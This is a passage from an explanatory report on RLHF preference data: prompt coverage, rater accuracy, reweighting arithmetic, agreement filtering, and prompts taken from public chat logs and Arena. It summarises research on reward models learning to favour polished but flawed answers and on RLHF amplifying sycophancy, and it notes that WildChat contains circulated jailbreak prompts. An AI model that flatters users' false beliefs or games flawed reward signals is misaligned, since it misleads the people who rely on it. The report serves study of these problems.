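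| Stanford SHP | Posts on online forums | 199.5 |
| StackExchange | Questions on question-and-answer sites | 200.1 |
| OpenAI Summarize | Texts to summarize | 336.0 |

The rater-written prompts averaged about 12 to 24 words, and those from StackExchange about 150. Part of this gap comes from the setting, since someone posting on a forum has to explain everything at once, while someone in a chat can add details later. The caption says that prompts include earlier turns of the conversation, but the figures are consistent only if prompts exclude them. In Meta's data, the average prompt and response total 265.5 tokens, while the average whole example has 798.5. So if a rater pasted a report and then asked four questions about it in separate messages, only the first of the five prompts would look long.

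A few prompts could also have been very long, but the averages are too low for there to have been many. If 2% of Anthropic's helpfulness prompts had been 1,000 tokens long, those alone would have brought the average to 20 tokens. A forty-page lease might have 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens. At most one prompt in about 1,500 could have been that long, even if all the others had been empty.

A prompt's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. "Can I take ibuprofen with lithium?" is a short question, but a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. A request to summarize a five-page letter from a school is long but easy. In Anthropic's usage data, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. The table is therefore good evidence that rater-written data contained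 few documents, but poor evidence that it contained few hard questions.

OpenAI's summarization data shows that raters can judge longer prompts when someone else supplies the text, but those texts averaged only about 250 words, which takes a minute to read.

### Why reading time sets the limit

To compare two reviews of a forty-page lease, a rater has to know something about leases and read this one. If the lease is 20,000 words long, reading it at 250 words a minute takes 80 minutes, before the rater has looked at either review. A property lawyer would know which clauses to check first and would make fewer mistakes, but would still have to read most of the lease and would charge more per hour. Hiring experts therefore helps much less with long documents than with short, difficult questions.

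Some questions about long documents are quick to judge. A rater who asks for the notice period in a lease can search for "notice" and compare the answers with the clause. Summaries and reviews take longer to judge because an answer can fail by leaving something out. A rater who has read only the two summaries of a lease can't tell that both omit a clause allowing the landlord to end it early.

People who use AI agents at work have the same difficulty with the agents' output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Many of them build tools to monitor the agents instead, but a rater paid to compare two answers has no such substitute for reading.

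### How Meta trained Llama 3 on long documents

Llama 3 can take in up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's researchers report that fine-tuning on short examples alone made the model significantly worse at using long inputs, so they needed long ones too. They called it "largely impractical" to have people annotate such examples, because reading long texts is tedious and slow. They used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write them instead:

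- For questions and answers, they split long documents into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had a model write questions and answers about randomly chosen pieces. In training, the new model got the whole document.
- For summaries, a model summarized each piece and then summarized the summaries. It also wrote questions that required an understanding of the whole document.
- For code, they removed an important file from a collection of Python files. The model had to work out which other files depended on it and write the missing code.

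The researchers found that results across short and long inputs were best when these examples made up 0.1% of the mix. The long examples averaged 38,136 tokens and the whole mix averaged 846, so they accounted for about 5% of the text. Someone reading at 250 words a minute would need nearly two hours to read one of them, compared with about eight seconds for the average prompt in Llama 3's preference data, which is 44.5 tokens long.

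Meta added no long examples at the next stage, where it trained the model on preferences with direct preference optimization. Using only short preference data did not harm performance on long inputs, as long as the earlier fine-tuning had been good. The researchers suspected this was because preference training updated the model fewer times.

This result weakens the argument about rater-written prompts, because the assistant apparently didn't get worse at long documents even though the preference data lacked them. But the researchers checked that performance didn't fall, which leaves open whether long preference data would have improved it. The long-input scores they published also come largely from tests with definite answers. The largest Llama 3 model scored 95.2% on questions about long texts and 98.1% on finding several facts planted in a long text. A model can score this well and still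 write a lease review that a lawyer would dislike, which is the kind of fault preference data is meant to correct.

### Long prompts in the HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia's HelpSteer preference datasets show that documents are scarce even when users write the prompts. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first HelpSteer dataset as consisting entirely of business requests involving a document, such as summarizing it, answering questions from it or extracting information. Its prompts averaged 2,491.8 characters, or about 400 words.

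Wang and colleagues took more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users chose to share their conversations. The average prompt length fell to 712.6 characters, even though some prompts included several turns. The researchers expected ShareGPT to have fewer of the document tasks that businesses need, so they added a small number of their own. They also removed prompts containing code, because their annotators weren't programmers.

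People probably don't publicly share conversations that contain a contract or a medical record, so ShareGPT may understate how often users paste documents. Still, the change from the first version to the second shows that prompts from users aren't necessarily longer. The kind of prompts a company asks for, or where it looks for them, can affect their length more than who writes them.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* also took its prompts from users' conversations, and it limited the context, meaning the request and any earlier conversation, to 2,000 words. The average context was 2,638 characters long, and coding contexts were the longest, averaging 3,343. A contract of five or six pages could exceed the limit, no matter how many users had asked about contracts. Nvidia had three to five people judge every pair, so a 2,000-word context took them a combined 24 to 40 minutes to read, before they read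 the responses. The limit would also have excluded long documents if raters had written the prompts.

### Reward models for long inputs

If people seldom judge answers about long documents, reward models may be bad at scoring them. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, which tests reward models on this kind of scoring with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In its simplest task, the reward model has to pick the better of two answers to a question about a long text.

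The researchers first tested four models that write out their judgments instead of returning a score. On inputs under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, about 3,000 words, the accuracy of all four fell below the 50% expected from random choice. None recovered consistently at greater lengths. One large model, Llama-3.3-70B, got 0% on the longest reasoning inputs.

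Tang and colleagues found that long inputs often led models to answer in the wrong format. Many of the failures therefore probably contained no usable choice, so a score that far below chance doesn't mean the model preferred bad answers. In other cases the model's written explanation contradicted its choice. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The labels in this test came from automatic measures. Tang and colleagues took existing questions with reference answers, had various models answer them, and ranked the results with a formula suited to each task. For summaries, they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches the reference summary. They considered human annotation "infeasible at scale" for inputs this long, much as Meta had.

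The researchers also needed labels to train better reward models, and they got them from other models in two steps. First, they picked out the parts of a long text that mattered for the question and had a strong model judge the answers using only those parts. They then put the rest of the text back and trained the new reward model to reach the same judgment from the full document. Second, several existing reward models scored each answer separately, and the researchers used the judgment on which those models agreed most.

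Training raised the overall score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 31.3 to 43.9, slightly above the 40.9 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model was still not very good, since random guessing would score 37.5. It picked the better of two summaries 68% of the time but scored only 52% on questions about long documents.

Synthetic labels help, and they may be the only affordable way to get large numbers of judgments on long inputs. But they can miss factual errors. A summary can share most of its wording with the reference and still get the rent wrong, and the mistake would barely lower its ROUGE-L score.

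### How much of the shortage comes from raters writing the prompts

Rater authorship explains very little of the shortage of long-document requests. Llama 2 could handle only about 4,000 tokens at once, including the conversation so far and the answer, so Meta's raters could not have used a forty-page lease. Llama 3 could handle much longer inputs, but Meta still found human annotation of them impractical. HelpSteer3's prompts came from users, and its makers still excluded long contexts. The shortage comes mostly from the effort of reading long documents, and would remain even if raters stopped writing prompts.

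Weak models explain part of the shortage of hard technical requests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the largest Llama 2 base model solved 29.9% and the largest Llama 3 model 89.0%. A rater who asked Llama 2 for a complicated program would often have received two broken ones and had little reason to prefer either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* likewise attributes the simple prompts in early datasets to the limited models of the time. It suggests that ChatGPT users in early 2023 may also have kept their requests in other languages simple because they expected less. If so, even people who didn't have to label anything were choosing easy requests.

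Comparing raters' prompts from 2022 with chatbot traffic from 2026 exaggerates any reluctance among raters to write work requests, because what people want from AI also changed in those four years. Anthropic collected its helpfulness data before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, when hardly anyone regularly used a chatbot for work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT, and that those using it at work were over twice as likely as those using it elsewhere to have it produce something or carry out a task.

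Meta's two collections come closest to separating these causes, because raters wrote the prompts for both. The average prompt grew from 31.4 tokens for Llama 2 to 44.5 for Llama 3, and Meta made the prompts more complex as the models improved. Some of that growth comes from a different mix of subjects, since general English prompts in the Llama 3 data averaged 36.4 tokens. Even so, raters can write longer and harder prompts when the models are better and the company asks for them.

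Rater authorship probably matters most for specialist professional questions. A question about two medicines fits into a small context window and takes seconds to read, and a model from 2023 would have given an answer worth judging. Collecting it required a rater who would think to ask it and could tell whether the answer was safe. Few of the raters are likely to have been pharmacists, though neither Anthropic nor Meta published their occupations.

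## Missing prompts and wrong labels: two faults and their arithmetic

Missing prompts and wrong labels need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse. Small worked examples, with made-up figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, show why.

### Shares and accuracy

Requests can be sorted into kinds, such as everyday questions and hard professional ones. Three numbers describe each kind:

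- d, its share of the prompts in the data
- u, its share of the requests that users make
- J, the raters' accuracy as defined earlier, now averaged over prompts of that kind

Coverage is poor where d is far below u, and the rate of label error is 1 − J. A dataset can match users' requests perfectly and still have many wrong labels, or it can have correct labels throughout but contain only prompts about recipes.

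*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a theorem that applies to both faults. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and a developer minimizes the pairwise loss with unlimited data, the reward model reproduces the raters' choice probabilities for the comparisons in the data, with no guarantee for other comparisons. So if raters tend to choose the wrong answer to a kind of question, even a perfectly trained reward model will too.

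### When hard requests are scarce

Suppose raters write 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are hard, while 20% of users' requests are hard. The developer can correct the mix by multiplying each prompt's term in the loss by u/d, where u is the share of users' requests at that difficulty and d is the share of raters' prompts. Each of the 100 hard prompts gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each of the 9,900 easy ones gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. Hard prompts then carry 20% of the total weight, which matches their share of users' requests.

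This costs precision, because any quirk in a hard prompt now counts twenty times. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect the loss to the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

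= 10,000² / (100 × 20² + 9,900 × 0.81²) ≈ 2,150

| Hard share of the data | Hard prompts | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 500 | 4 | 6,790 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 2,150 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 250 |
| 0% | 0 | None possible | None |

(Illustrative figures for 10,000 prompts when 20% of use is hard.)

Even an effective sample size of 2,150 overstates how useful the data is, because the reward model still has only 100 hard prompts to learn from. "Hard" is also a broad category. If 90 of those prompts are about code and 10 about medicine, while each subject makes up 10% of use, the code prompts get a weight of 11 and the medical prompts a weight of 100, and the effective sample size falls to about 850. Maia Polo and Vicente proved that, with a large enough sample, describing the examples in more detail can never raise the effective sample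 size.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage. They assumed a true reward for every answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the reward model's scores with it:

average error in use ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the data)

C is at most the product of two factors. The first measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from those that raters compared. The second measures the mismatch in prompts. It is the root mean square of the weights u/d over the data, which is 2.16 in the example.

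The limit has to allow for large errors on rare prompts. Suppose the reward model is perfect on easy requests but overrates every answer to a hard one by 0.5. Only 1% of the training data is hard, so the model's root-mean-square error on that data is 0.05, and it looks accurate. In use, where 20% of requests are hard, it overrates answers by 0.10 on average, close to the limit of 2.16 × 0.05 = 0.11. Label error increases the second factor in that product, because a reward model that fits wrong labels is further from the true reward even on its own training data, and the developer can't see this from the labels.

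If the hard share is zero, u/d is undefined, the limit no longer applies, and no weighting helps. The developer then has to rely on generalization from other requests, which may still work. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes reward models that score an answer by adding up weighted features. Such a model can learn a feature's weight only from comparisons between answers that differ in that feature. If everyday pairs have taught the model to value correct sums, that will help with tax questions that no rater wrote. But if the better tax answer is the one that uses this year's threshold, and no pair differed in that or anything similar, the data can't determine the weight on that feature.

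The same reasoning applies to prompts that are in the data. A reward model learns nothing about a break clause from hundreds of lease reviews if both answers in every pair miss it. Good coverage therefore depends on the answers as well as the prompts.

Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case with four possible answers in which the standard fit keeps leading to poor choices, however much data the developer collects. An answer that raters have seldom compared can get a high score by chance, and an assistant trained to find high scores will then favor it. They proposed pessimism, which means lowering the scores of answers that the data cover badly. They see the usual penalty for straying from the starting model as a rough version of this. Pessimism can stop an assistant from favoring answers with unreliable scores, but the assistant can't learn from it what a good lease review looks like.

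Reweighting can also lose its effect in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades with repeated passes through the data if the network can fit every example. Some forms of regularization, which discourages extreme fits, restored part of the effect. If a reward model has memorized all 10,000 labels, giving 100 of them more weight changes little.

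Pukdee and colleagues used real data to test how much coverage matters. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested them on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They also calculated each dataset's "connectivity", which measures how well its comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
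|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| Stanford SHP (forum posts) | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 3.3 | 74.0% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, although connectivity didn't predict the order within each half of the table. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the gap to the emphasis on safety in the Anthropic and PKU data. The result therefore supports the theory about coverage in general but provides little evidence about hard requests.

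### When raters misjudge hard requests

Now suppose that the hard prompts are in the data, and that each comes with a plain, correct answer and a polished one with a hidden flaw. A rater spots the flaw with probability k and then chooses the correct answer. A rater who misses it goes by presentation, and picks the plain answer only 30% of the time. The correct answer's chance of winning is

J = k + 0.3 × (1 − k)

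With enough of these pairs, the gap between the two learned scores approaches ln(J/(1 − J)), the log-odds of the correct answer winning. A positive gap means the reward model scores the correct answer higher. For comparison, the last two columns below are for raters who choose at random when they miss the flaw.

| k | Correct answer wins (presentation) | Score gap | Correct answer wins (coin toss) | Score gap |
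|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | +2.59 | 95% | +2.94 |
| 0.5 | 65% | +0.62 | 75% | +1.10 |
| 0.29 | 50% | 0 | 64% | +0.59 |
| 0.2 | 44% | −0.24 | 60% | +0.41 |
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 | 50% | 0 |

(Illustrative figures.)

For raters who go by presentation, the gap changes sign at a k of about 0.29, and below that the reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher. Random guessing only shrinks the gap, which stays positive as long as raters do better than chance overall.

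A reversed gap is much worse than a small one because the last stage of RLHF magnifies the gap. According to the formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), ideal training with a penalty of strength λ for departing from the starting model multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the assistant at first gives the two answers equally often. If the raters have a k of 0.2 and otherwise toss a coin, the assistant gives the correct answer 98% of the time after training. If they go by presentation instead of tossing a coin, it does so 8% of the time, even though both groups of raters spot the flaw equally often.

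Developers can correct for random error if they know how common it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization which assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped. In effect, it replaces the observed share of wins with

(observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.2, a true share of 93% appears in the data as about 76%, and the formula recovers the 93%. If ε is 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information. But if a developer applies the same correction to the hard requests above, where raters who went by presentation chose the correct answer 44% of the time, the result is 40%. Under the formula, 44% means a preference for the flawed answer that wrong labels have moved closer to 50%, so the correction moves the estimate further from the truth.

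Errors in real data probably aren't uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, while most correction methods assume constant error rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a flip depend on the content and the two answers. This approach is more realistic, but it can't fully solve the problem if most raters make the same mistake. From the labels alone, 44% could equally mean that the correct answer really was slightly worse.

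Whether low expertise just adds noise depends on what raters do when they can't judge a comparison. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) modeled raters whose choices approach a coin toss as a comparison moves away from what they know, but never become more likely to be wrong than right. In a simulated walking task with four artificial raters, sending each comparison to the best-qualified one raised the average reward from 259 to 890. The simulation used each rater's exact expertise, which a company wouldn't know, and some comparisons were outside everyone's expertise. The model suits raters who realize they can't tell and guess, but raters misled by confident prose and neat headings are closer to the presentation example.

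### Filtering by agreement

One way to remove bad labels is to have three people judge every pair and keep only the prompts on which they all agree. If the raters are independent and each is right with probability J, a prompt survives with probability

J³ + (1 − J)³

At an accuracy of 90%, 73% of prompts survive. At 60%, only 28% do. Suppose that 20% of the prompts are hard, and that raters are 60% accurate on those and 90% accurate on the rest. After filtering, the hard share is

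(0.20 × 0.28) / (0.20 × 0.28 + 0.80 × 0.73) ≈ 9%

So the filter cuts the share of hard requests by more than half, even if the developer only wanted cleaner labels. (These figures, too, are illustrative.)

Requiring three raters to agree raises the share of correct labels among the surviving hard prompts from 60% to 77%. However, this works only if raters beat chance. If they are right 44% of the time, as in the presentation example, only 33% of the surviving labels are right. This is because requiring agreement triples the log-odds of a correct label, whether they are positive or negative. When most raters are wrong, the developer loses hard prompts and the remaining labels are less accurate.

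Independence is a strong assumption, because raters who follow the same instructions, use the same search engine and like the same kind of formatting will often make the same mistakes. If all three always chose alike, every prompt would pass the agreement check, and the check would be useless.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 is equivalent to about 48 independent raters. These figures are also illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that stress might push many raters' choices in the same direction. But its distinction between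 imprecision and bias applies to any shared habit. Correlation makes the average choice less precise, while the shared bias remains in the average however many such raters a company hires.

### Requests without a right answer

J is meaningful only if a competent judge would prefer one of the answers. This is a reasonable assumption for a question about drug interactions, but much less reasonable for a wedding poem or advice on whether to forgive a brother.

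Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no stable preference, especially on questions of value. Raters may form an opinion on the spot, or answer only because the task requires it. In two datasets, one of them PRISM, the researchers found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

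This makes disagreement hard to interpret. If three raters disagree about a prompt, they may lack the knowledge to judge it, or they may want different things. An agreement filter removes the prompt in either case. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that discarding prompts with high disagreement excludes cases that are truly complex.

### What cautious raters gain and lose

A rater who writes only requests they can judge keeps k high but reduces coverage. We can see whether this trade-off is worthwhile by comparing two invented datasets of 10,000 prompts each. In both, every hard prompt again offers a choice between a plain, correct answer and a polished, flawed one. Cautious raters write 100 hard prompts and judge them with a k of 0.9. Bold raters write 2,000, matching the 20% share of hard prompts in use, and judge them by presentation, with a k of 0.2.

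The cautious dataset gives an estimated score gap of +2.59, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.4. The bold dataset gives −0.24, with a standard error of about 0.05. Its estimate is precise but has the wrong sign, even though it has perfect coverage and twenty times as many hard prompts. Collecting more data in the same way would shrink the standard error without correcting the sign. In this case, the raters' caution is clearly better for the assistant.

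The answer changes if the bold raters are a little more competent. With a k of 0.5, their gap is +0.62. This is smaller than it should be, but it has the right sign and is just as precise. The cautious raters' 100 prompts might also come from only two or three professions, while the bold raters' 2,000 might cover dozens. A developer would then do better with the bold raters, because covering many kinds of request is worth the weaker signal on each.

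Judging your own prompts also doesn't guarantee a high k. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. They proved that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds across such pairs determines which kind of answer the reward model scores higher on average. They conjectured that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the false belief.

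For example, a rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds might ask which one to take, and prefer the answer that names one. The question would seem easy to judge, so the rater would have no reason to avoid it. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. If it is right, keeping to familiar subjects protects raters from errors they can foresee, but not from those caused by mistaken beliefs they have never questioned.

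## Using prompts collected from real users

Developers can collect requests that people have already sent to a chatbot for their own purposes, and pay raters only to judge the answers. These prompts can include requests that no rater would have thought of. But a developer may still throw out prompts whose answers the raters can't judge.

### InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI used both kinds of prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that they needed raters' prompts to get started. OpenAI's customers at the time were using GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, so they seldom wrote instructions. A customer who wanted baby names might type the first two items of a numbered list and let the model carry on. The researchers therefore asked their raters, a team of about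 40 contractors, for three kinds of prompt:

- Plain prompts could be about any task, as long as the tasks were varied.
- Few-shot prompts combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets already marked positive or negative.
- Use-case prompts followed what people had said they wanted to do when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applications private, one rater first rewrote them as vague, general tasks.

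Use-case prompts help raters who can't think of anything to ask, because the idea comes from a prospective customer. But the rewriting removes the details that can make a professional request hard to answer.

In early 2021, OpenAI released a first model trained on these prompts. OpenAI then collected most of its prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out the models.

| Training stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers |
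|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote 80% of the 33,207 prompts for the reward model. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each.

In the demonstration data, raters' prompts averaged 437 tokens and customers' averaged 153, the opposite of what the Anthropic and Meta data would suggest. The raters' prompts were probably longer because few-shot prompts include worked examples. The answers raters wrote to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, compared with 88 for customers' prompts, which fits few-shot tasks with short answers, such as labeling a tweet.

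Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. They note that researchers design such tasks to be easy to score automatically, which is another way of selecting requests that can be judged. Classification and question answering, common in academic collections, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On customers' prompts, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN and T0 models nearly four times out of five.

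A third comparison bears more directly on rater-written prompts. It involved an intermediate model trained only on demonstrations, 89% of which were written for raters' prompts. On customers' prompts, the FLAN model beat this model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model beat it only 27% of the time. So training mainly on raters' prompts prepared a model for real customers' prompts better than training on academic tasks did. The comparison somewhat favors the intermediate model, because the same team of raters wrote its demonstrations and judged the results.

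OpenAI's collected prompts had gaps too. The researchers took none from products that companies had built on OpenAI's models, because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground. They also filtered out prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. They told raters to work out what the customer had wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Raters marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Some of the prompts that raters found unclear may have been clear to a colleague of the person who wrote them.

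### Three public logs and their users

Most researchers have no customers to collect prompts from, but they can use public conversation logs. One is ShareGPT, the collection of shared ChatGPT conversations that supplied most of HelpSteer2's prompts.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations from a free website they ran, which required no registration. Between April and August 2023, people at about 210,000 IP addresses used it to talk to 25 models. They could chat with one model or compare two, and nearly half of the conversations were with the default model, Vicuna-13B. Zheng and colleagues describe most users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. In a sample of English conversations, most questions were about coding and software. Some groups of prompts were so alike that the researchers suspected people had submitted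 them with scripts.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in this log as "evaluation sessions". People who test a model often ask questions they already know the answers to, so that they can catch mistakes. They may therefore write prompts they can judge, for much the same reason raters do.

The third log, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), came from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without needing an account, in return for letting the researchers publish their conversations. By May 2024, it had just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. In a sample the researchers classified, only 6.7% of the English conversations were about coding, and 61.9% were general assistance or creative writing. They had expected many users to work in IT, because the service was on Hugging Face,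 a site for sharing AI models. Anonymity probably attracted some users too. Automatic filters flagged about a tenth of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

One enthusiastic group can also skew a log. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring these logs, found a cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only conversations from before September 2024, because the later traffic had huge spikes that didn't look like ordinary conversation.

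The logs do contain longer prompts than most rater-written datasets:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Average tokens in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (helpful and harmless) | Raters | 18.9 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 69.8 |
| ShareGPT | Users | 94.5 |
| Dolly | Databricks contributors | 110.3 |
| WildChat | Users | 295.6 |

(The Anthropic figure is from Zheng and colleagues and the rest are from Zhao and colleagues. Both used Llama 2's tokenizer.)

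Dolly is an exception because its prompts, though written for the dataset, were longer than those in two of the logs. WildChat's prompts vary widely around their average length, with a standard deviation of 1,609 tokens, so some must have been thousands of tokens long. Some may be pasted documents, but others are probably reused templates. For example, thousands of WildChat conversations contain copies of long "jailbreak" prompts, which people circulate online to get around a chatbot's restrictions.

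Prompts from real users can be more specialized than the ones raters write, and also much vaguer. One WildChat user asked how to find out why an invoice was missing from a revenue report in Zuora, a billing system, although someone had posted the invoice and distributed the revenue correctly. A rater with an empty prompt box would be unlikely to think of that. Another user wrote that they were buying a junkyard car that hadn't run since 1975, but didn't ask anything.

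Zhao and colleagues tested how well each dataset covers the others by training a copy of Llama 2 on its opening prompts and measuring how well that copy predicted the opening prompts of the other datasets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted prompts from OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any other copy, except those trained on these two datasets. WildChat's prompts therefore seem to cover much of what volunteers write, although the dataset's size probably helped. The test included no sample of professional use, so it didn't measure how well WildChat covers that.

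### How raters' limits come back

Wang and colleagues chose ShareGPT as the main source of prompts for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 because they believed it covered a diverse range of real uses. They then hired about 1,000 raters in the United States and removed the prompts that these raters couldn't be expected to judge.

The raters were fluent in English but not necessarily in other languages, so the researchers removed prompts that weren't in English. This probably removed few prompts, since about 92% of the messages in ShareGPT are in English. The researchers also removed prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages, because the raters couldn't judge code. That filter would catch a prompt that included a broken function and asked for help, but might miss one that asked for a new program in plain words. It could have removed a large part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains many coding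 questions.

Wang and colleagues also told raters to skip anything with personal information, such as a name, address or phone number. This protects the people concerned, but contracts, medical letters and job applications are full of such details. Unless a log's publisher has already replaced those details, a rule like this removes many of the documents that people use at work.

The last filter removed prompts whose answers raters disagreed about too much. At least three raters scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their scores were more than two points apart, two more raters scored it, and Wang and colleagues kept the three closest scores. If the remaining scores for either answer were still more than two points apart, they dropped the prompt and both answers, which removed about 10% of the samples. They chose this lenient threshold partly because raters can disagree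 out of taste as well as misunderstanding. The filter could still have removed more hard prompts than easy ones, but they don't report which kinds of prompt they lost.

The researchers also tried to keep unusual and demanding prompts in the data. They used software to sort the prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each, so a topic with 50 prompts could count for as much as one with 5,000. They also had a language model rate each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, then drew equally from the first four levels and twice as heavily from the fifth. If every level had enough prompts, a third of the sample would come from the most complex level, however rare such prompts were in ShareGPT.

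This kind of sampling takes little work and can correct for a log in which most people ask simple things, but it can't restore the code prompts that the researchers had already removed. The complexity rating also gave weight to prompts with several requirements, which aren't necessarily hard to judge. Anyone can check whether a birthday poem rhymes, mentions three cousins and avoids the letter z. Most people can't judge an answer to the earlier question about ibuprofen and lithium, even though the question is simple. Nvidia's next dataset, HelpSteer3, did include code.

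### Users as judges

Users can also judge the answers to their own prompts. The best-known example is Arena, the model comparison site. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of university researchers, and later became the independent LMArena. By 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any request and get answers from two anonymous models. They can keep chatting before they vote for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

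Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions. The largest topic made up only about 1% of the total, so the range was wide. But they expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that their prompts might not reflect specialized fields. The share of conversations in English has since fallen, from 77% in the data up to January 2024 to slightly more than half in the newer data in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

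Visitors don't have to vote. If they can't tell which answer is better, they can close the page or choose a tie, and neither provides a preference pair. Voting is also optional in Showdown, a ranking by the data company Scale AI that falls somewhere between paid rating and ordinary use. Scale's annotators chat with models in an app that occasionally asks them to compare two answers. According to Scale Labs, they can skip any comparison or opt out altogether. The company sorts the prompts by profession, using the job titles on the annotators' resumes.

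Voluntary voting lets people keep to what they can judge, much as raters do when they write their own prompts. But users make this choice after they have written the prompt, so a question that was too hard for its author to judge is still in the log. A developer can give that question to a specialist, which is impossible with a question that a rater avoided writing.

"Both are bad" votes don't produce a winner either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed nearly 1.3 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that hadn't changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so newcomers alone can't explain the increase. Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

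This is reassuring for preference pairs, which depend only on which answer is better, but less so for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which depend on what the user has come to expect. If users' expectations rise, a developer who combines several years of these ratings might conclude that an unchanged assistant is getting worse.

### Hard prompts and expert prompts

Many people who visit Arena aren't asking for help with anything. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, found that first-time users often just typed "hello" or another greeting. Limiting each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts to 25 appearances removed 8.6% of all votes.

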